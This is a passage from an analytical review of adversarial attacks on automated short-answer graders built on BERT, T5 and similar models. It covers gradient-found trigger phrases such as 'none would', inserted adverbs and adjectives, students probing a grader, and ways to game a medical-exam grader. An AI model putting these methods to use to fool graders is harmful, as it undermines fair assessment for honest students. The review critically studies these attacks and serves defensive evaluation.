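| Unseen answers | 249 | 31 (12.4%) | 53 (21.3%) | 8.8 points | "none varies", "none would" |
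| Unseen questions | 368 | 101 (27.4%) | 138 (37.5%) | 10.1 points | "none would" |
| Unseen domains | 2,228 | 491 (22.0%) | 826 (37.1%) | 15.0 points | "none elsewhere" |

The 138 and 826 "flips" that the paper reports on the other two test sets include wrong answers the grader also accepted without the phrase. Subtracting these leaves 37 and 335 acceptances due to the phrase. On every test set, the phrase accounted for fewer than half of the accepted wrong answers.

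The two phrases that tied on unseen answers differed in how often they made the grader label an answer contradictory. Of the 249 answers, the grader labelled 7 contradictory without a phrase, 19 with "none varies" and 92 with "none would".

Choosing the best of 20 phrases by their results on the test set makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. A fairer test would have chosen one phrase on Beetle and reported only its results. The bias is probably small for this grader, because "none would" did nearly as well as the best phrase on all three sets (21.3%, 37.5% and 36.4%).

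More importantly, Filighera and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers pass with two random words in front. Any two words make an answer longer, and Willms and Padó's grader accepted longer answers more often, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the search.

Work on film reviews suggests that gradients may matter less than the method implies. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, drew words at random and kept those that most misled the model. Their phrase, "pointless sooooo lifeless", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11%, while the gradient search cut it to 9%. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where random search cut accuracy from 89% to 20% and the gradient search cut it to 9%. However, they allowed opinion words, which an attacker can find without much searching. No equally obvious words make an answer look correct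 to a grader for every question.

### Phrase length and search objective

Wallace and colleagues found that longer phrases worked better. On positive film reviews, one added word left the model with an accuracy of 46%, three words with 29% and ten with 13%. On the BERT grader, two tokens worked best:

| Length | Best phrase | Accepted, of 249 unseen answers | Compared with no phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
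| No phrase | – | 31 | – |
| 2 tokens | "none varies", "none would" | 53 | +22 |
| 3 tokens | "heats affected penetrated" | 42 | +11 |
| 4 tokens | "##ired unaffected least being" | 9 | −22 |

If the paper counted all lengths the same way, wrong answers were much less likely to pass with the four-token phrase than without it. A student also couldn't type the phrase exactly, because it contains "##ired", a token that BERT uses only in the middle or at the end of a word.

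Filighera and colleagues count only changes to "correct" as successes, while Wallace and colleagues count any wrong label. Filighera and colleagues suggest that this is why the two studies differ, but it can't explain the film-review results, because those models had only two labels. The search is a more likely cause. If a good two-token phrase exists, a good four-token phrase should too, since the other two tokens could be filler with almost no effect. The search may have missed such phrases, or it may have found long ones that worked on Beetle but not on SciEntsBank.

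The researchers also compared three objectives for the beam search, using 100 candidates and keeping four partial phrases at each position. The simplest objective was the number of answers the grader labelled correct. The figures below are percentage-point increases over the base error rate.

| Objective | Best phrase | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of "correct" labels | "none cause" | 4.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
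| Original loss | "nobody penetrated" | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Targeted log-softmax | "none elsewhere" | 7.6 | 5.4 | 15.0 |

Filighera and colleagues call the three objectives relatively similar, and their totals are. But with the base errors subtracted, the targeted objective gained almost twice as much as the original on unseen domains. They also found that phrases from the original objective led the model to label more answers contradictory, as expected from the reasoning behind the new objective. Each objective was run only once, though, and a second run might have ranked them differently.

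### Transfer to a second grader

Filighera and colleagues tested whether the successful phrases transferred to a second of their ten copies. The next table gives the change in the false acceptance rate, in percentage points, for the six phrases they report. They found these phrases by searching the first grader in the table.

| Phrase | First grader: answers | First: questions | First: domains | Second grader: answers | Second: questions | Second: domains |
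|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "none would" | +8.8 | +10.1 | +14.3 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −6.8 |
| "none varies" | +8.8 | +9.0 | +8.8 | +2.0 | −5.7 | −3.1 |
| "none elsewhere" | +7.6 | +5.4 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| "none else" | +8.8 | +9.5 | +14.7 | +11.6 | +15.8 | +13.2 |
| "nowhere changes" | +8.0 | +9.2 | +6.7 | +14.9 | +22.8 | +14.0 |
| "anywhere." | +5.6 | +1.1 | +8.6 | +5.6 | +2.2 | +17.1 |

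"Nowhere changes" worked better on the second grader than on the one the researchers had searched. On unseen questions, it raised false acceptances from 100 to 184 of the 368 wrong answers. That 50% rate is the highest in the study for that test set.

The phrases that worked best on the first grader did badly on the second. "None would" lowered the second grader's false acceptance rate on all three test sets, so a student who used it would have lost marks. The two graders have the same architecture, the same training data and almost the same accuracy on unseen answers and unseen questions. Even with a substitute model this similar, an attacker can't assume that the best phrase found on it will work on the real grader.

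An attacker could reduce this risk by training several substitutes and keeping only phrases that work on all of them. "None else" added at least 8.8 points on every test set for both graders. In their reading-comprehension experiments, Wallace and colleagues used two copies of a model at once to build phrases, which mostly improved transfer to other models.

Two details weaken the 50% figure as evidence of transfer. The researchers again picked the best phrases by their test results on the second grader. They also included phrases from a search on SciEntsBank's own training answers and don't say which search produced "nowhere changes", so an attacker without that dataset might not have found it.

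Transfer between two copies of one model is also an easy case. Evidence of transfer between less similar models comes from other tasks. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, phrases from two sentence-comparison models worked just as well on a third that used different word vectors. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that triggers from an older type of recurrent network cut a BERT film-review classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. These results make transfer between different types of grader plausible, which weakens secrecy as a protection, but Filighera and colleagues left other types of grader to future work.

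### How much a student would need to know

Filighera and colleagues calculate that, with a pass mark of 50%, a student could pass an exam graded by the first model by knowing 20% of the answers, and one graded by the second model without knowing any.

Suppose the student knows a share k of the answers and puts the phrase before a wrong answer to every other question. If the grader accepts every right answer and a share p of the wrong ones, the expected score is k + (1 − k)p. It reaches 0.5 when

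k = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

At 37.5%, the first grader's rate on unseen questions, k is 0.125 / 0.625 = 20%. A student who uses no phrase also needs to know less than 50%, because the base error rate of 27.4% already lowers k to 31%. Ordinary errors therefore account for 19 of the 30 points between 50% and 20%, and the phrase accounts for the other 11. For the second grader, the phrase lowers k from 31% to zero.

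| Grader and test set | k without a phrase | k with the best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| First, unseen answers | 43% | 36% |
| First, unseen questions | 31% | 20% |
| First, unseen domains | 36% | 21% |
| Second, unseen answers | 39% | 26% |
| Second, unseen questions | 31% | 0% |
| Second, unseen domains | 30% | 7% |

The figures of 20% and zero apply when the grader has a reference answer for each exam question but was not trained on scored answers to it. If the school has trained the grader on answers to the same questions, the first row for each grader applies, and the student has to know 36% or 26%.

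The calculation also assumes that all questions carry equal weight, that there is no partial credit and that the grader never rejects a right answer. Real graders reject some, and if one accepts a fraction a of right answers, the formula becomes k = (0.5 − p) / (a − p). Willms and Padó's RoBERTa accepted about 87% of the correct answers to unseen questions. At that rate, the student would have to know 38% without the phrase and 25% with it, instead of 31% and 20%.

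An expected score of 50% does not guarantee a pass. If the grader accepted each wrong answer on a 20-question exam with a probability of one half, independently of the others, a student who knew nothing would pass 59% of the time. At the second grader's base error rate of 27.2%, the same student would pass about 2.5% of the time, so the phrase would still be well worth using.

The most doubtful assumption is that a student who knows nothing would write wrong answers like those in the dataset. Filighera and colleagues warn that the phrases don't work on arbitrary answers, and that many of the answers that passed showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic. In one of their examples, pupils had to explain how to tell which of two minerals is harder, and the reference answer was that the harder one scratches the other. One pupil wrote "that it stay the scratch", which the grader accepted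 once "none exits" was added to the front. The pupil evidently knew that scratching was involved. Many other answers with the merged label "incorrect" are also partly right.

A student who knows nothing about the topic would write fewer such answers, so the acceptance rate for that student is probably below 50%. The study reports no results for a phrase used alone or before an off-topic answer, so how far below is unknown. The claim that a student could pass without answering a single question correctly fits the numbers if partly right answers count as incorrect, but it doesn't follow for a student who knows nothing.

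### Would anyone notice?

"Nowhere changes" is a strange way to begin an answer, especially every answer in an exam. A teacher who read even a few would probably notice, but the 2020 study didn't test this with human readers. Filighera concluded in her doctoral thesis, *Automatic Short Answer Grading Using Neural Models* (2023), that existing attacks are "difficult to employ in typical summative assessment scenarios", meaning exams that count towards a grade. She therefore developed the attack that inserts adjectives and adverbs.

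To make triggers read more naturally, Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted the search to common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases to which the language model GPT-2 assigned low probability. One trigger this produced for positive film reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The phrase is grammatical, but it states a negative opinion, so a model that classifies the altered review as negative is not simply mistaken.

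Fact-checking has the same problem. Of the 18 strongest one-word triggers that Atanasova and colleagues found, 8 were negations such as "nothing" or "nobody", which can make a true claim false. When they added a second objective that favoured words that preserved the claim's meaning, the attack from "supported" to "refuted" became much weaker, and the fact-checking model's F1 score was 0.70 instead of 0.06. For the attack from "refuted" to "supported", which is closer to what a cheating student would attempt, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.85 without any trigger.

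The grading phrases also rely on "none" and "nowhere", but Filighera and colleagues attacked answers labelled "incorrect", not those labelled "contradictory". A negation could turn a contradictory answer into a right one, but is much less likely to supply what an incorrect answer lacks. The grader was therefore mostly wrong to accept these answers. No one has yet tested whether a phrase that reads naturally could have the same effect.

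### Triggers and newer graders

Nobody appears to have published a test of the gradient search on a newer fine-tuned short-answer grader. The multilingual dataset by Laarmann-Quante and colleagues contains no triggers found by searching, and Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues focused on what test takers do when unsure of an answer.

One reason for this shift is that the search takes skill. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, excluded attacks that use gradients or search a model's whole vocabulary, because ordinary students couldn't carry them out. They fitted a simple regression to human essay scores to find which text features went with high marks, then wrote attacks around those features. One fabricated essay, which repeated a generic conclusion full of adjectives and adverbs,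 got 800 points out of 1,000 from a BERT scorer and 560 from a scorer built on Phi-3, a newer language model with 14 billion parameters. Both scorers grade Brazilian Portuguese essays without a reference answer, so the result can't be applied directly to short answers, but it does show that a reusable attack on a fine-tuned scorer can be made without gradients.

*GradingAttack* (2026) uses a gradient search to find tokens that change the grades given by prompted large language models. The 2020 results are still the main evidence on searched triggers for fine-tuned short-answer graders, and they come from two copies of one BERT model.

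## Adjectives and adverbs inserted into wrong answers

Filighera and colleagues built their 2022 attack from ordinary adjectives and adverbs because a student could pass off heavy use of adverbs as a writing style, whereas software can easily flag a trigger phrase that a student puts before every answer. The attack needs only the grades that students get on practice work.

### How the attack works

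The words come from the Brown Corpus, in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. The program collects adjectives that stand directly before a noun or pronoun, and adverbs that stand directly before a verb. For example, it collects "blue" from "the blue hat" but not "alive" from "the hat was alive". It then drops function words and keeps the 100 most frequent adjectives and the 100 most frequent adverbs, because frequent words attract less attention than rare ones.

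The program then takes a wrong answer and tries every adjective before every noun and pronoun, and every adverb before every verb, one insertion at a time. In the germinating-seed example, the pupil's point was that the root needs to help the plant stand up. Written as a single sentence, this has two nouns ("root" and "plant") and three verbs ("needs", "help" and "stand"), so there are 2 × 100 + 3 × 100 = 500 versions. One of them has "immediately" before "needs", the change that got the pupil's answer accepted.

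Finally, the program counts how often each word turned a rejected answer into an accepted one. A student would memorize the words with the highest counts before the exam and insert them into any answer they were unsure about.

Compiling the list takes many submissions. Thirty students submitting 20 practice answers each would make 600 attempts, barely enough to test every insertion in one short sentence. The attack is therefore realistic only if the platform allows almost unlimited resubmission or if someone automates the submissions. Filighera and colleagues consider such access likely, because unlimited feedback is one of the main attractions of automatic grading.

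### Results on SciEntsBank

The researchers attacked two graders, one built on BERT and one on T5. T5 is a later Google model with about twice as many parameters, and it writes out its label as text instead of computing a number for each label. They started only from incorrect answers that the grader had rejected, so the results don't include wrong answers it already accepted before the attack.

The table shows how many answers BERT accepted after at least one of the insertions. The percentages are out of all the answers that Dzikovska and colleagues list as incorrect in each test set. For comparison, the last column gives the net gain from the best trigger phrase on the 2020 BERT grader.

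| Test set | Incorrect answers | Newly accepted with some insertion | Accuracy loss | Gain from best trigger, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | 249 | 26 | 10.4 points | 8.8 points |
| Unseen questions | 368 | 61 | 16.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Unseen domains | 2,228 | 342 | 15.4 points | 15.0 points |

Accuracy loss is a fairer measure here than for the triggers. Only changes to "correct" are counted, so all of the lost accuracy comes from extra false acceptances.

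T5 lost more than BERT, between 16.4 and 20.9 points depending on the test set. Before the attack, it had been more accurate than BERT on unseen questions. Filighera and colleagues conclude that at least some of this advantage came from unreliable features of the text. That may be right, but a grader that correctly rejects more answers also has more answers open to this attack, and the additional ones may be the hardest to judge.

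The researchers compared their method with TextFooler, a published attack that replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the probability of the label changes, then replaces the words whose deletion changes it most. The researchers didn't run it on T5, because T5 doesn't readily provide these probabilities. On BERT, inserting words lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points more than TextFooler did across the three SciEntsBank test sets.

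However, TextFooler was faster on every dataset because it focuses on a few important words, while the insertion attack tries every option. The comparison shows that an attacker who sees only grades can do as well as one who sees probabilities if the number of attempts doesn't matter.

The researchers also ran both attacks on two datasets about whether one text follows from another (RTE and MNLI) and one about whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). TextFooler did better on these, by 2.9 to 8.1 points. Across all four datasets and both models, inserting a word lowered accuracy by 8 to 22 points.

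### Testing many words and using one

These figures count an answer as broken if any of the hundreds of insertions gets it accepted, whether one word works or fifty do. A student in an exam gets only one attempt at each answer, so their chance of getting a wrong answer accepted depends heavily on how many of the words work.

Suppose a grader rejects four wrong answers, but inserting "immediately" makes it accept the first, "large" the second and "complete" the third, while no insertion works on the fourth. Its accuracy on these answers falls by 75 points, but a student who always inserted "immediately" would gain on only one of the four. The loss can be large even if each word rarely works. If each of 500 insertions had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would work on about 39% of the answers (1 − 0.999^500).

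Real insertions aren't independent, since an answer that passes with one word is likely to pass with others. A student could therefore do much better than 0.1%. How much better depends on whether the same few words work on many answers, which could be tested by choosing words on one set of answers and trying them on another. The journal version of the study doesn't report such a test. It describes choosing the most successful words as the way a student would prepare for the exam, but all the accuracy losses it reports come from searching for insertions that work on the test answers themselves.

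On unseen domains, the best trigger, a fixed two-word phrase, gained almost as much as the insertion attack, which tried every insertion on every answer and chose a separate word for each. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different copies of BERT and the researchers chose the best trigger by its test results.

*Towards Generating Counterfactual Examples as Automatic Short Answer Feedback* (Filighera, Tschesche et al., 2022), by some of the same researchers, gives a further hint about edits made without a search. The study aimed to help students by finding the smallest change that would make a wrong answer right. It tested several editing programs on answers that a BERT grader had rejected, including Polyjuice, which makes changes such as negating a sentence or swapping its key phrases, without consulting the grader. On SciEntsBank, Polyjuice's edits got only 1.0% of the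 incorrect answers to familiar questions accepted, and 2.5% of those to new questions.

Another program used the grader's gradients to find the words that most affected the grade, replaced them, and kept whichever version came closest to being graded "correct". It made at most 112 attempts per answer and changed about 16% of the words on average. It got 33.2% of incorrect answers accepted on familiar questions and 31.1% on new ones. A student couldn't imitate it, because the program had learned from correct student answers and had access to the reference answer.

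Some of the edits might have been real corrections. An expert in computer networks checked 106 successful edits to undergraduate answers about networking, from another dataset, and found that 103 had not corrected the answer. One edit changed "the issue with this case" to "the issue with this narcotic". Nobody rechecked the SciEntsBank edits, and at least one of them looks like a real improvement. A pupil had written that plucking a rubber band harder makes the sound "lower", and the edited answer said that it makes the sound louder.

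A student preparing adjectives in advance would choose ones that had already worked on the grader, so Polyjuice's low rate is not a direct estimate of their success. But the gap between about 2% and about 33% shows how much the success of small edits can depend on searching for the right edit to a particular answer.

### Why one extra word can be enough

Filighera and colleagues expected the successful words to be those that occur more often in correct training answers than in incorrect ones. The SciEntsBank training data has some general differences of this kind:

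| Average per training answer | Correct (2,008) | Incorrect (2,462) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Adjectives | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Adverbs | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Correct answers contain more adjectives and adverbs than incorrect ones, but much of the difference is because correct answers are longer. Adverbs make up about 4.5% of the words in correct answers and 4.3% in incorrect ones, which is no real difference given the rounding. For adjectives the shares are 8.2% and 6.8%, so correct answers contain somewhat more of them for their length. Inserting a word also makes an answer slightly longer, which could help it by itself, as length did with the RoBERTa grader that accepted repeated answers. The researchers didn't insert neutral words, such as extra nouns, to separate the effect of length from that of adjectives and adverbs.

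They then looked at the individual words that worked most often. These were either much more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones or almost absent from the training data. The researchers suggest that some of the rare words worked because BERT represents them with vectors close to those of words common in correct answers, as with the near-synonyms "complete" and "entire". "Better" was an exception, occurring 15 times in incorrect answers and only 4 times in correct ones.

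The first group supports their explanation. The second is harder to interpret, because many adjectives that are frequent in general English are probably rare in children's science answers, whether or not they fool the grader. The multilingual study's examples include the Brown Corpus words "christian", "southern" and "nuclear". To show that rarity matters, the researchers would need to compare the successful words with the unsuccessful ones, and they report no such comparison.

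The grader was already unsure about most of the vulnerable answers. When BERT correctly rejected an incorrect answer, it usually gave a probability of 0.8 to 1 that the answer was incorrect. For most of the answers it later accepted because of an insertion, that probability had been only 0.45 to 0.65 before the insertion. Afterwards, BERT was about as unsure as before but favoured "correct".

Suppose a grader gives an answer a probability of 0.50 of being incorrect and 0.40 of being correct. The two underlying scores in its final layer then differ by ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22. At 0.90 and 0.08, they differ by 2.42. Changing the second grade to correct would take a shift about eleven times as large, which a single adverb is unlikely to produce. Filighera and colleagues point out that a school could have caught many of the altered answers by sending low-confidence cases to a person.

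Some of these answers may have been borderline because they were partly correct. The researchers don't report how many of the 26, 61 and 342 answers were partly correct. The networking dataset in their feedback study separates partly correct answers from incorrect ones, and there the gradient-guided edits got 24 of 83 partly correct answers accepted, compared with 3 of 17 incorrect ones. Partly correct answers were accepted more often, as expected, but 17 incorrect answers are too few to establish a difference.

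### What seven human graders noticed

An attack that fools the software may still fail if a teacher reads the answers. An inserted word might also make a wrong answer correct, such as adding "complete" to "a circuit" when the right answer is "a complete circuit". Filighera and colleagues therefore asked seven people to rate answers that had fooled T5.

All seven human graders regularly marked short answers at university, mostly in computer science. They came from India, Iran, Syria, Slovenia and Germany, and none was a native speaker of English. Four, assigned at random, saw 30 original answers by pupils, and the other three saw the same answers with the inserted word. Each answer belonged to a different question, and the researchers had picked the shortest ones that made sense without a graph or table. The graders had the reference answers and knew that some responses might have been manipulated.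 They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounded, how correct it was, and how strongly they suspected an attempt to cheat an automatic grader.

The average rating for naturalness fell from 3.68 to 3.09. The researchers think this is mostly because their program placed the words clumsily, and that a student could fit them in better. Correctness didn't rise, and the test ruled out an increase of half a point or more (p = 0.015). This supports the claim that the inserted words generally fooled the grader without improving the answers.

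The dataset labels all 30 original answers as incorrect, but the human graders, surprisingly, gave them an average of 3.01 out of 5 for correctness, almost exactly the middle of the scale. If these answers are typical, the attack often moves a half-right answer from no credit to full credit. This would also fit the finding that the automatic grader was unsure about the vulnerable answers before the attack.

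The altered answers didn't make human graders significantly more suspicious. When a grader gave a suspicion rating of 4 or 5, the survey asked whether they would act on it, for example by speaking to the student. Graders who saw the original answers said they would act in 14 of 120 cases (12%), compared with 5 of 90 (6%) for those who saw the altered answers.

The human graders hardly agreed on which answers were suspicious, so their average ratings are weak evidence of whether the inserted words made an answer look suspicious. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.13 for suspicion in one group and −0.11 in the other, compared with 0.51 and 0.55 for correctness.

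The small number of human graders is a further problem. The statistical tests treat the 30 answers as the sample, but the researchers randomly assigned graders to groups. There are only 35 ways to divide seven people into groups of four and three, so even if all three who saw altered answers had found them less natural than any of the other four did, that result would occur by chance once in 35 times (p = 0.029). The study's p-value for naturalness, 0.004, is therefore too low as a guide to what other human graders would think. One person in the group of four also rated naturalness quite differently from the other three, which can noticeably shift the average in a group that small.

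The study's results make a large rise in suspicion unlikely for these answers and readers. Filighera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a small one, and that American schoolteachers might be better at telling an altered answer from a badly written one.

Each person also saw only one answer to each question, and the inserted words varied from answer to answer. In a real exam, a teacher could read twenty answers by the same student and notice "immediately" in most of them. A student with a short list of prepared words would be likely to produce that pattern, but the study didn't test whether human graders would recognize it.

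The ratings for the original answers suggest a risk for honest students, because the human graders tended to suspect those who wrote poorly or didn't know the answer. Suspicion of these answers rose as ratings for naturalness (rank correlation −0.41) and correctness (−0.51) fell. All 14 cases in which the graders would have acted involved unaltered work. One of the seven graders said that it was hard to tell bad English from unnatural responses.

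### Random insertions in four languages

Laarmann-Quante and colleagues inserted adjectives and adverbs into answers in their multilingual tests of per-question classifiers. Their program drew words at random from the 100 most frequent adjectives or adverbs in each language instead of searching for words that worked, so the results are closer to what a student could do with no knowledge of the grader. But the program also inserted far more words, putting an adjective next to every noun or an adverb into every sentence, which produced phrases such as "the high student could of improved the experimental open design".

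The program made 1,000 altered answers per question and method for each set of training answers. The table gives the percentage of these that each model rejected.

| Training answers | Question 1: adjectives | Question 1: adverbs | Question 2: adjectives | Question 2: adverbs | Question 10: adjectives | Question 10: adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pupils, all | 94.1 | 92.9 | 44.8 | 53.5 | 33.6 | 43.0 |
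| English pupils, 300 | 88.4 | 93.9 | 27.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| English crowd workers | 99.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.7 | 85.9 |
| German crowd workers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.6 | 91.2 | 76.7 | 93.0 |
| French crowd workers | 100.0 | 99.2 | 89.0 | 98.6 | 87.6 | 97.4 |
| Spanish crowd workers | 99.9 | 97.5 | 75.1 | 87.4 | 66.9 | 80.8 |

Some of these rates look much worse than anything in the BERT study. With the full English data, the model for question 10 gave at least one point to two thirds of the answers with adjectives. Most of the accepted answers with adjectives got one point, and a few got full marks.

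It is unclear how much of this the inserted words caused. The program started from every answer that human graders had scored zero, and Laarmann-Quante and colleagues don't describe removing those that the model already accepted. They also don't report how often the models accepted the same answers unaltered, so readers can't subtract the base error rate.

The French results for adverbs on question 1 suggest that base errors are included. The model accepted 8 of the 1,000 altered answers, all with full marks, and all 8 were the same student's answer with different adverbs. This question had 125 zero-scored French answers, so if the program spread the alterations evenly, it made eight versions of each. The model would then have accepted every version of one answer and no version of the other 124. The simplest explanation is that it had already accepted that answer without an adverb.

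The repetition also makes the samples less informative than they look. Only 43 of the 300 English answers to question 2 have a score of zero, so each of the 43 appears about 23 times among the 1,000. A base error on one of them could lower the rejection rate by more than two percentage points.

The share of zero-scored answers in the training data predicts the results well. That share was below 20% for five of the 18 models, and these five had the lowest rejection rates for both adjectives and adverbs. They were the four models trained on English pupils' answers to questions 2 and 10 (two per question) and the Spanish model for question 10. Such models may accept more wrong answers of every kind. The insertions may also add to the problem, because an adjective before every noun breaks up the word sequences that the models learned from, and these models may give points by default when they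 recognise little in an answer.

Adjectives fooled the models at least as often as adverbs did on questions 2 and 10. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues suggest that this happened because the program inserted more adjectives than adverbs, which made the answers longer, and the models use answer length as a feature. Grammar apparently mattered little. The program didn't adjust adjective endings in German, French or Spanish, whereas English adjectives needed no endings. Yet the models trained on those three languages rejected fewer of the altered answers than the English crowd-worker model on only some questions, and they nearly always rejected more than the models trained on English pupils' answers.

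## Strategies students could use unaided

Students can try to fool an automatic grader by copying words from the question, listing several possible answers, or writing down every relevant term they can think of. None of these strategies requires software or a prepared word list. Researchers have simulated them on several graders, and one group asked students to find their own. Evidence that students use such strategies in real coursework comes mainly from press reports about one platform.

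### Students try to fool a BERT grader

For *Fooling it* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing had 24 students at the Technical University of Darmstadt attack their rebuilt BERT grader. The students were taking a course on educational technologies and had little experience with language processing. For a week, they could type answers into a web page and see which of the three labels the grader chose. They knew that the grader used BERT but saw no probabilities or other details. Fourteen of them reported the most interesting mistakes they had found and commented on the grader, in a voluntary exercise that earned bonus points in the final exam.

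The questions included three from SciEntsBank that were in the grader's training data and a set on computer science that wasn't. The researchers asked the students to concentrate on the SciEntsBank questions. The students submitted 620 answers. The researchers excluded one, which was an attempt to run code on the system, and the table shows how the grader labelled the other 619. The students supplied the true labels themselves, and the researchers don't report rechecking them.

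| Students' own label | Answers | Graded correct | Graded incorrect | Graded contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 262 | 130 | 129 | 3 |
| Incorrect | 328 | 44 | 273 | 11 |
| Contradictory | 29 | 10 | 19 | 0 |

The grader accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%. The same type of grader accepted 12.4% of pupils' ordinary incorrect answers to familiar questions. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of one percentage point.

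The one-point difference between 12.4% and 13.4% doesn't show how much the students' efforts added, because the two sets of answers have little in common. The 12.4% comes from children who were trying to answer correctly, and nearly half of their "incorrect" answers were partly right. The 13.4% comes from adults who wrote wrong answers on purpose, mostly to three questions. Some of those answers were probably much further from the truth than a typical pupil's mistake. Measuring what the students added would require honest wrong answers to the same questions.

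The 13.4% also includes every failed attempt. A student might submit nine wrong answers that the grader rejects, find a trick with the tenth and then stop. That student's success rate would be 10%, even if the trick would have worked every time afterwards. Filighera and colleagues treat 13.4% as a lower bound on what students can do because, they say, students typically stopped submitting wrong answers once they had a reliable strategy. The task also rewarded any kind of grading mistake, so the students spent some of their effort trying to get correct answers rejected.

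Contradictory answers passed more often, at 10 of 29 (34%). The sample is small, and several answers may be variations by one student, but the examples suggest that the grader accepts wrong answers because they share words with the reference answer. On the question about the germinating seed, where the reference answer includes the word "water", the grader accepted "The plant needs no water" and "Because the seed needs to stay away from water." It also accepted "plant water." and "Because Chewbacca eats plant water." It rejected "Because the seed needs liquid", which is closer to the truth but doesn't contain the word "water".

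Another question asked for the definition of a controlled experiment, in which only one variable changes at a time. The grader accepted a reversed definition, in which only one variable is held constant. It rejected "An experiment with only one person" but accepted the same words with "None exists" in front. That phrase closely resembles triggers the researchers had found with a gradient search, such as "none would" and "none else". They don't say whether the student discovered it independently or had heard of the earlier work.

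In their comments, six of the 14 students said the grader accepted answers because they contained the right words, regardless of the words' order or role in the sentence. Four called it brittle because small and often meaningless changes altered the label, and three noticed it ignored negation or reversal. One complained that it accepted text copied from Wikipedia, which is plagiarism but not a wrong answer. Only one student thought the grader worked well enough.

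The most common complaint, from eight students, was that the grader rejected correct answers. The table supports them, since the grader accepted only half of the answers that students considered correct. A student who couldn't get a valid answer accepted would have good reason to look for words that made the grader more likely to accept it.

### Question words and lists of answers in a medical exam

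The medical grader that Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues attacked with words from the questions is called ACTA. It belongs to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces exams for American medical students. ACTA uses a version of BERT and gives each new answer the label of the nearest scored answer.

Each question describes a patient and asks for something specific. In one, a 26-year-old man has had tingling fingers and toes for three days and is too weak to get out of bed. The student has to name the most likely diagnosis, and the accepted answers include "Guillain-Barré syndrome". The researchers had 36,735 real answers to 71 such questions, which 24,235 examinees had written in an end-of-semester exam.

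They simulated three strategies for a student who doesn't know the answer:

| Strategy | Simulated answers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random words from the patient description | 14,657 | 6.1% |
| A summary of the case, written by ChatGPT | 573 | 18.9% |
| The correct answer combined with plausible wrong ones | 584 | 43.5% |

Variants of the first strategy include using consecutive words, scattered words or only medical terms. The researchers labelled every simulated answer as wrong. Three of the answers exactly matched correct answers in the training data, but mislabelling them does not change these percentages.

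The summaries are less clearly nonsense than random words are. One of them was "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" (the breakdown of red blood cells). The correct answer was hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder, so the summary contains part of the diagnosis but misses the cause.

Results also vary between questions. The researchers plotted the answer vectors for two questions. The simulated answers overlapped considerably with the correct answers for one question but were mostly separate from them for the other. Each question has only about eight summaries and eight mixed answers, so a few weak questions could account for much of the 18.9% and the 43.5%.

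#### How much of this is ordinary error?

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't report how many ordinary wrong answers ACTA accepts. They give an F1 score of 0.9845 on real answers, and this sets a limit. If TP is the number of correct answers accepted, FP the number of wrong answers accepted and FN the number of correct answers rejected, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

ACTA's F1 score of 0.9845 means that its false positives and false negatives together equal about 3.1% of its true positives. Even if every error were a false positive, ACTA would accept about three wrong answers for every 100 correct ones.

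The upper limit on ACTA's base error rate depends on how many of the real answers were wrong. If half were, ACTA accepted at most 3.1% of the wrong answers, and even random words from the description were accepted more often than ordinary wrong answers. If only a quarter were wrong, the limit rises to 9.4%, and the random words may have had no advantage. The summaries and mixed answers were accepted at rates well above both limits.

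By the formula used for the trigger phrases, a student who copied random words whenever they were stuck would need to know 47% of the answers to expect a score of 50%, and one who wrote summaries instead would need to know 38%. A real student could also make a sensible guess at the diagnosis, which might work more often than copying.

#### When is a mixed answer wrong?

One of the mixed answers was "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease bronchiectasis", where the correct answer was bronchiectasis. A teacher who gives credit for any correct diagnosis would accept it, while one who counts only the first would reject it. Under the exam's guidelines, an answer that combines right and wrong diagnoses scores nothing, so this one is marked wrong.

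The rule makes sense for an exam that asks for the single most likely diagnosis, because otherwise a student could list every disease they remembered. However, it means that the 43.5% measures something different from the other two rates. ACTA correctly matched many of these answers to the right diagnosis but failed to apply the rule about what else an answer may contain, so its grading of them would have been accurate in a course without that rule.

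Listing answers helps only if the list includes the right one. If a student has narrowed the diagnosis to two equally likely diseases, choosing one at random succeeds half the time, which is better than 43.5%. With three candidates, a guess succeeds a third of the time, so listing all three would be better if ACTA accepted longer lists as often as shorter ones. It may not, since each extra disease could make the answer less similar to the correct one.

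An earlier study found a higher success rate for lists. According to Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, Baldwin and colleagues tried six strategies on a similarity-based medical grader in *The Vulnerability of AI-Based Scoring Systems to Gaming Strategies* (2025). Five used the text of the question: random words, consecutive words, random medical terms, keywords picked out by an expert, and a summary by GPT-3.5. These succeeded between 6% and 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers of which only one was right, succeeded 57% of the time. At that rate, even a student choosing between two answers would do better to list both than to guess one.

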